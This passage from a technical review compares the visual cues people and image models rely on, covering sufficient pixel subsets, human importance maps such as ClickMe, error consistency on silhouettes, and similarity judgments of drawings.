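People's accuracy again fell sharply from the smallest recognisable crop to the next reduction, often when the crop no longer showed the hand touching the object. The model's performance declined gradually, and its confidence sometimes rose as the crop shrank. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues attribute this to the model's use of surrounding objects and simpler visual features. But human recognition determined which crops counted as minimal, so Funke and colleagues' objection applies to the difference in sharpness. The rise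 in confidence is more informative because it suggests that some of the removed content had counted against the right answer.

They also scrambled the order of the frames in the minimal crops. People still recognised many actions if the important objects were visible, while the change often had little effect on the model. As with shuffled tiles, this shows only that the model didn't need the order.

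### Pixels that are sufficient but mean nothing to people

A minimal patch is a solid square, so it usually contains something that a person could at least describe. A search that may keep any pixels at all can end with something much stranger. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels that keep a network confident while a neutral value hides all the others. If $f_c$ is the probability for category $c$ and $x_S$ is the image with only the pixels in $S$ visible, the condition is

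$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is a minimum confidence such as 0.99.

The program starts with the full image, hides each remaining pixel in turn, and permanently removes the one whose absence lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until it has ranked all the pixels, then keeps as many of the pixels removed last as it needs to reach the threshold. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so this takes about 525,000 runs of the network. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 1.26 billion.

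Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version for ImageNet, called Batched Gradient SIS. One backward pass gives the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates the effect of hiding each pixel. The program uses these estimates to rank the pixels and removes $k$ at a time, so an image with $p$ pixels needs roughly $p/k$ passes. At 100 pixels per pass, the larger image needs about 500 passes. The estimates may be wrong, but the program checks the final set on the network, so the set is certainly sufficient, though it may be bigger than necessary.

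On CIFAR-10, three kinds of CNN needed, on average, less than 5% of an image's pixels to be 99% confident. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of the pixels in every image, about 51, and measured accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Complete | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
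| 5%, chosen by the search | 5%, chosen by the search | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

All three networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the complete photographs. Four people classified 100 of the sparse images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown complete photographs. The four may have used colour, since a few blue pixels suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network's strong evidence for a category comes from pixels that mean nothing to people.

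Carter and colleagues use the fourth row of the table to answer the objection that such sparse images are out of distribution. A new network trained only on the selected pixels classified new sparse images almost as well as an ordinary network classifies photographs. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the whole dataset. Ordinary training does not discourage a network from using such patterns, because they also help it classify the test images.

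The fourth row may overstate how much information the pixels contain. The search chose them to support the first network's answer, which was usually right, so their positions could reveal that answer to the new network, as masks can in ROAR. A tester could check this by painting the surviving pixels the same colour and training another network on their positions alone. Random positions reveal nothing about the answer, so the 51.3% in the last row is good evidence that even scattered pixels contain some information, though far less than the fourth row suggests.

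The subsets also depend heavily on the network. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another copy, trained from different random starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same pixels. Many different sets of pixels are evidently sufficient, and each network responds to its own. Vision-language models also differ in which parts of an image help them. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) selected the crop that most improved one model's answer to a question about an image and gave it to another model. On average, the second model gained 44% as much from that crop as from its own best crop. This wasn't a minimal-patch test, because a helpful crop need not be sufficient on its own and the benchmarks included questions about documents and charts. But the result is a reason to search separately for each vision-language model rather than assume that the same regions matter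 to all of them.

### Photographs recognised by their borders

Carter and colleagues searched ImageNet images for subsets of pixels that kept Inception v3, a CNN, at least 90% confident. The subsets contained 9.1% of the pixels on average and often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, these pixels were concentrated along the image borders, even though the objects are usually near the centre.

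Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the subsets show only that background pixels can be enough. The network may not need the bamboo when the panda is visible.

The border pattern also depends partly on which version of the search is used. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version found subsets near the edges, whereas the original version produced different maps for the same kind of photograph. For one network, even the original version favoured the bottom border, but only because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. All these subsets are sufficient, so the maps are valid, but none of them shows everything the network uses.

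Some evidence suggests that these sparse cues cause errors on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the subsets were smaller for photographs that a network got wrong than for those it got right. This is surprising because the networks were less confident when they were wrong, so they should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

Averaging the scores of several networks made the subsets larger, probably because a few pixels that are enough for one network are rarely enough for the others. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing also made them larger. Hiding pixels this way lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 75.1% to 80.4%.

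### Prints made for networks

A search can start from nothing and add only what makes a network respond, instead of removing pixels from a photograph. White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, made abstract ink prints of ImageNet categories this way, including a cello, a cabbage, a hammerhead shark and a tick. His drawing system places a few strokes and randomly varies their position, thickness and colour. Six CNNs trained on ImageNet score the results, and the search looks for the drawing that scores highest for the chosen category. White then printed the drawing in ink and gave the networks a photograph of the print.

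All six networks used to make the print of a tick gave it very high scores for "tick", as did seven others not used to make it. One of the seven gave the print a higher score than it gave any of ImageNet's 50 test photographs of ticks. However, all 13 networks had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so their agreement could come from quirks of that dataset rather than from what ticks look like. White also made a print with networks that he had trained on more than a thousand pictures of human eyes. Google Vision, a commercial service with unknown training data, labelled it "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is a better test of transfer than the tick print, but it covers only one print.

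People could match the prints to their categories too. White showed 12 students four pairs of prints and asked them to choose between "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish" for each pair. All 12 got all four right, which random guessing would almost never produce. But choosing from a list of four very different things is much easier than naming the prints without one.

White concludes that people and networks share visual representations of these categories. The survey supports the weaker claim that forms these networks score highly also resemble the objects to people who have few alternatives to choose from. The networks are all CNNs from 2019 or earlier, and a transformer or vision-language model might respond differently to the same prints.

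The prints transferred between networks much better than the sparse pixels of Carter and colleagues, probably because White's search was more constrained. Each drawing had to work on six networks at once, so a pattern that worked on only one would have scored poorly. The system could also draw only with strokes, and these had to survive printing and photography, which would destroy an arrangement of 51 exact pixels. People could match the resulting forms to a category, but they could hardly classify the specks that the unconstrained search found on similar CNNs.

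## Comparing the cues people use with those models use

The search for minimal patches needed thousands of people for ten photographs. Comparing people with dozens of models on thousands of images requires a way to measure what people rely on with fewer participants per image. Researchers can ask people to point out the informative parts of a picture, record where their eyes rest, or hide parts and see when recognition fails. These methods can produce different results for the same picture.

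### Pointing, looking and masking

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, used an online game, ClickMe, to record which parts of a photograph people find most informative. A player sees a photograph with the name of its object and paints over those parts with the mouse. A CNN then tries to name the object from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the right label is among the network's top five or after seven seconds, and faster success earns more points. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. A pixel's importance is the share of players who painted it. For animals, players mostly chose the face, even for snakes. For vehicles, they favoured wheels, engines and cockpits.

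A ClickMe map records what players think would help a partner. Players already know the answer, so they may leave out something that helped them recognise the object. They could also learn what this particular network responds to. Linsley and colleagues consider that unlikely, partly because the maps correlate strongly with those from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both players were people. Clicktionary covers only a few hundred images because pairing players was too difficult on a larger scale.

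Eye trackers record where people's eyes rest (fixations), but people may not use those parts of the image. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017), which introduced the game Clicktionary, found at best a weak association between the parts players chose and maps of what attracts attention in the same images.

Masking tests whether people can recognise an object from the chosen regions. Linsley and colleagues asked 120 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether a picture contained an animal. Visual noise hid all but a share of the most important pixels. Half of the participants saw pixels chosen using ClickMe maps, and the other half saw pixels chosen using Salicon, a dataset that uses mouse movements during task-free viewing as a substitute for eye tracking. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 40% of the important regions visible, which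 was 6% of the image, while the Salicon group needed the whole image to reach its best accuracy. The ClickMe regions were sufficient for this task, but detecting an animal is easier than naming a cat, and the test doesn't show that the regions were necessary.

### Correlating two maps

To compare a human map with a model's attribution map, researchers usually rank the pixels in each by importance and correlate the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $i$, and no ranks are tied, Spearman's rank correlation over $n$ regions is

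$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose people rank a cat's ears first, then its eyes, tail and back, while a model ranks the ears first, then the tail, back and eyes. The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 6 and $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$.

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling. They split the participants at random into two halves, correlate the halves' average maps, and repeat this many times. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) obtained a ceiling of 0.66 for ClickMe from 1,000 splits. They divided each model's correlation by this ceiling, so a correlation of 0.4 becomes an alignment of 61%.

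This ceiling is probably too low. It comes from comparing one half of the participants with the other, whereas each model's map is compared with the average of all participants, which is less noisy. The usual correction would raise the ceiling to about 0.89 and lower an alignment reported as 38% to about 28%. The models' ranking would stay the same.

### More accurate networks with less human maps

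Fel and colleagues compared ClickMe maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. DenseNet121, a CNN, matched best, with an alignment of 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy on ImageNet (85.8%), but its alignment was only 22%, the same as that of the much less accurate BagNet-33 (63%). The pattern was similar with Clicktionary maps.

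Players tend to paint near the centre, where the object usually is. As a control, Fel and colleagues therefore used the average of all ClickMe maps, which is the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this control.

They then trained networks to produce more human maps. Let $g$ be the network's gradient map for an image and $h$ the human one. Their method, the neural harmonizer, minimises

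$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \big\rVert_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is again the penalty for wrong answers. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several sizes, so the maps have to match both roughly and in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only values above the mean, so the comparison covers only the important regions. The last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

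A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. The networks were tested on new photographs, but the maps were made by the same method as in training. A network trained to have human-like gradients might still respond differently when a whole region disappears.

Fel and colleagues have some evidence against this. They asked 199 people to tell animals from non-animals in 200 masked photographs, and gave the networks the same task. They compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. More accurate networks again resembled people less. The harmonised transformer came much closer to the human curve, although its training hadn't included this task, so harmonisation changed the network's answers as well as its maps.

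*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes later tests of hundreds of networks, including newer ones, from a public library covering a decade of designs. Alignment with ClickMe was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps explained about half the variance in the human maps, and dropped sharply among more accurate networks. Training data and methods helped predict alignment in the less accurate group but not in the more accurate one.

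The position of the peak makes the cause less certain. Adversarial training and gradient maps both concern tiny changes to pixels, so an adversarially trained network might match people better only because its gradients are cleaner. Fel also reports a link between robustness and human-like explanations in networks that limit how quickly their output can change as the input changes. Repeating the comparison with masks instead of gradients would show how much of the trend depends on the mapping method.

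These surveys also compare networks that differ in many ways at once. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the training objective. The objectives ranged from learning only to name images to learning only which images are likely to occur. Networks trained between these extremes matched people best on all six benchmarks, including ClickMe. The training objective alone can therefore affect alignment with people. However, the versions trained on ImageNet worked on a compressed code instead of pixels, which makes them harder to compare with ordinary networks.

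### Failing on the same images

Error consistency compares observers without using any maps. It measures whether two observers tend to get the same images right and wrong. Accurate observers agree on many images even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, then

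$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers each name 80% of 100 images correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, then $\kappa = (0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$. They are both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8, twice as many shared failures as chance predicts.

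The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. High consistency also doesn't identify the cue that made an image difficult. But unlike map correlation, the measure works for any model that gives answers, including closed assistants.

### Accuracy and agreement on silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) used error consistency to compare 45 models with people on silhouettes. This was one of four tasks on perceptual grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together.

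| Task | Test images | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name a black silhouette from 16 categories | 80 | Answers of ten people to each image |
| Pick the odd colour out of three | 120 | Similarity judgments from 20 people |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | A published limit of 6 to 12 colours |
| Pick the odd object out of three photographs | 500 | The choice most people made |

The models included 15 image encoders, seven open vision-language models and 23 closed ones from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The vision-language models answered in words. For the encoders, Athreya and Malladi averaged the vectors of other silhouettes in each category and chose the category whose average was closest to the test image's vector.

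Only the silhouette task had both correct labels and individual human answers, so it is the only one with a $\kappa$. The human answers came from Geirhos and colleagues' silhouette experiment. The average person was right 71.9% of the time, and the average $\kappa$ between two people was 0.489. The table shows some of the models.

| Observer | Accuracy | $\kappa$ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
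| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.172 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these reached the human level of consistency: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. SigLIP and CLIP both learned from images and text, but SigLIP was more accurate and shared fewer of people's errors.

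The paper's title overstates these results. Across all the models, accuracy and consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to agree with people slightly more. The title fits the open vision-language models better, since all those that surpassed people in accuracy had a lower $\kappa$ than LLaVA-1.5, which did not.

High accuracy can also limit $\kappa$. A model that never fails has a $\kappa$ of zero with any imperfect observer, because they have no errors in common. In this test, an observer with 85% accuracy could still reach a $\kappa$ of 0.62 with one at 72%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why most models were below 0.489.

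The four best models also do not agree with people more than people agree with one another. The human figure is an average over pairs of people whose agreement ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, and the most typical person had a $\kappa$ of 0.616 with the whole group. Small differences between models are also unreliable with only 80 images.

The comparison of accuracy is less fair. In Geirhos and colleagues' procedure, people saw each picture only briefly and had to answer quickly, while the models had no such limit. The encoders, unlike the assistants, also had labelled silhouettes to learn from, although the assistants may have seen these public images in training.

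Results on the other tasks suggest that a model that resembles people on one task may not do so on another. Correlations between the models' rankings on any two tasks were only 0.15 to 0.62. BEiT was the worst at naming silhouettes but the best at counting colours, with 92.5% correct. On the odd-object task, always choosing the first position would match people 39% of the time. None of the open vision-language models did better than that, and the best closed model, GPT-5.5, matched people 56% of the time. No group of models reproduced the human limit on distinguishing colours in a scatterplot.

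### Gaze and vision-language models

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared people's fixations on 4,887 photographs of scenes with the points two open models listed when asked where they would look. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed the scene freely to remember it. Zhang gave the models similar instructions. These are the average correlations for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-32B.

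| Instruction to the model | With people searching | With people viewing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| View freely, object present | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| View freely, object absent | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The model matched people best when both had the same goal. The scenes without the object are the stricter test because the model has to predict where a bottle would be, for example on a table, instead of pointing to a visible one. Gemma-4, the other model, gave similar results.

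These maps are made from the points the models listed when asked where they would look, so they don't show which regions the models' other answers depend on. Maps made from the models' attention weights changed with the goal in the same way but matched human fixations less closely than the listed points did. The human fixations also changed with the instructions, so a fixation map from free viewing is a poor standard for a model that has to name an object.

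Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, measured how much each object in a photograph affects descriptions of it. A program removed one object at a time and filled the gap. People and a vision-language model each described the original and edited versions, and a language model measured how much the descriptions changed. The object whose removal changed a description most counted as the most important.

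The most important object was the same for GPT-5.4 and people in 63% of 307 photographs. Two groups of five people agreed with each other in 73%. DeepGaze, a model trained to predict where people look, picked the same object as people in only 46%. Because people and GPT-5.4 described the same edited pictures, this compares the cues they rely on better than a gaze map would.

Removing one object at a time still misses evidence that other objects also provide. Wen and colleagues give the example of a birthday party, which people might recognise from the candles and hats even without the cake. Removal can also create new evidence, as when a table disappears and leaves its plates floating. A model may also describe the missing object as still present because the surroundings suggest it.

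### Similarity judgments of drawings

In other experiments, people judge which pictures look alike. For *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, Mukherjee and Rogers (2024) showed 85 people three drawings at a time and asked which of two was more similar to the third. The 128 drawings were of birds, dogs, cars and chairs. They used the answers to place the drawings on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. They then tested how well a network's internal responses could predict the distances on this map.

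CLIP explained 84% of the variance, followed by ResNet-18 with 73%. A vision transformer trained only on category labels explained 43%, the least of any network tested. CLIP had the same transformer design, so its advantage over that model must come from its training, though not necessarily from the captions.

The category people recognised, however, explained 91% of the variance by itself, so someone who sees two dogs may call them similar because both are dogs. Within a category, the overall form that remains after blurring explained 50% of the variance on average, and the amount of drawing devoted to each part explained 28%. People agreed with one another 73% of the time. No network by itself predicted their individual choices that well, but a network combined with the other features did.

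Mukherjee and Rogers repeated the experiment with 40 people and 64 abstract shapes that look like no real object, to reduce the influence of familiar categories. CLIP was again the best network, with 79%, but VGG-19 was close behind with 76%. CLIP's larger lead on the object drawings may therefore come mainly from separating the categories more clearly.

A low noise ceiling can make a model look better than it is. *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* (Qudrat, Taghian Alamooti and colleagues, 2025) tested two macaques on 1,000 QuickDraw sketches. The monkeys chose between two objects and were right more than 70% of the time. AlexNet, an early CNN, predicted which sketches they recognised with a correlation of 0.42, close to the noise ceiling of 0.4. Qudrat and colleagues conclude that the network closely approximates the animals' strategies. But the animals' answers were so noisy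 that networks using quite different cues might do equally well.

### What a mismatch can mean

If a human map and a model's map differ, the people and the model may rely on different regions of the image. The attribution method may also cause the difference, since gradients and masks can give different maps of the same network. So may the task, if people marked what makes an animal a dog but the network had to tell breeds apart.

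People and a network can use different cues even when their maps match perfectly. For example, people might use the position of a cat's ears while the network uses their pointed tips. Fel and colleagues added the masking experiment for this reason. But the network closest to people in that experiment was BagNet-33, which can't use the arrangement of parts. Its accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, even though people use arrangement to recognise objects. Similar behaviour on one task is therefore also weak evidence that the cues are the same.

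Very few maps show which regions people use to recognize abstracted images. ClickMe, Clicktionary, Salicon and the studies by Zhang and by Wen and colleagues all used photographs. The experiments on silhouettes and drawings recorded names or similarity judgments, not the regions people used. The order in which people draw strokes is only a loose substitute for these maps. A version of ClickMe that reveals a drawing stroke by stroke could provide them.

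Testers would have to score such maps differently, because blank paper inflates the correlation. For example, suppose a drawing is divided into 100 squares, 20 with lines and 80 without. The human map and the model's map are both zero in every blank square, but their rankings of the 20 squares with lines are unrelated. The rank correlation, with tied ranks averaged, is 0.98 over all 100 squares but 0 over the 20 with lines. Testers should therefore calculate both the model's score and the noise ceiling over only the squares with lines, or over the strokes.

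### Assigning a cue to people, the model or both

The measures make up for some of one another's weaknesses. To find out whether people, models or both use a certain cue in silhouettes of cats and other animals, a tester could combine the measures as follows.

1. **Match the tasks.** Give people and the model the same pictures and the same list of answers. Show people the pictures both briefly and for longer. Include pictures near the limit of what people can recognise and others near the model's limit.
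2. **Make two maps of the model.** Use methods with different weaknesses, such as gradients and random masks, and treat regions that both maps mark as candidates. For a closed assistant, use two kinds of mask. The maps only suggest what to test.
3. **Change the cue.** Redraw the outline without the ears, for example, and make an equally large change elsewhere as a control. Show both versions to people and the model. The effect of the cue is the drop in accuracy beyond the drop caused by the control.
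4. **Estimate the noise.** Calculate the human effect separately for two random halves of the participants, many times over, to see how much it varies by chance. Estimate the model's uncertainty by repeating the calculation with different random selections of the pictures.

Suppose this gives the following invented results, and that differences of up to 5 percentage points could be due to chance.

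| Change to the silhouette | Effect on people | Effect on the model | Who uses the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears smoothed away | 25 points | 22 points | Both |
| Lower half reversed | 30 points | 2 points | People |
| Fine sawtooth edge | 1 point | 40 points | The model |
| Black fill changed to dark grey | 0 points | 1 point | Neither |

"Neither" means only that the cue wasn't necessary, and it might still be sufficient on its own.

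The first row also needs another check because, although people and the model lose about the same accuracy without the ears, people might fail on the cats and the model on the foxes. The tester can calculate $\kappa$ between the model and each person on the earless pictures, then compare the average with the average $\kappa$ between two people. If the model's average is much lower, the ears matter to both, but for different animals.
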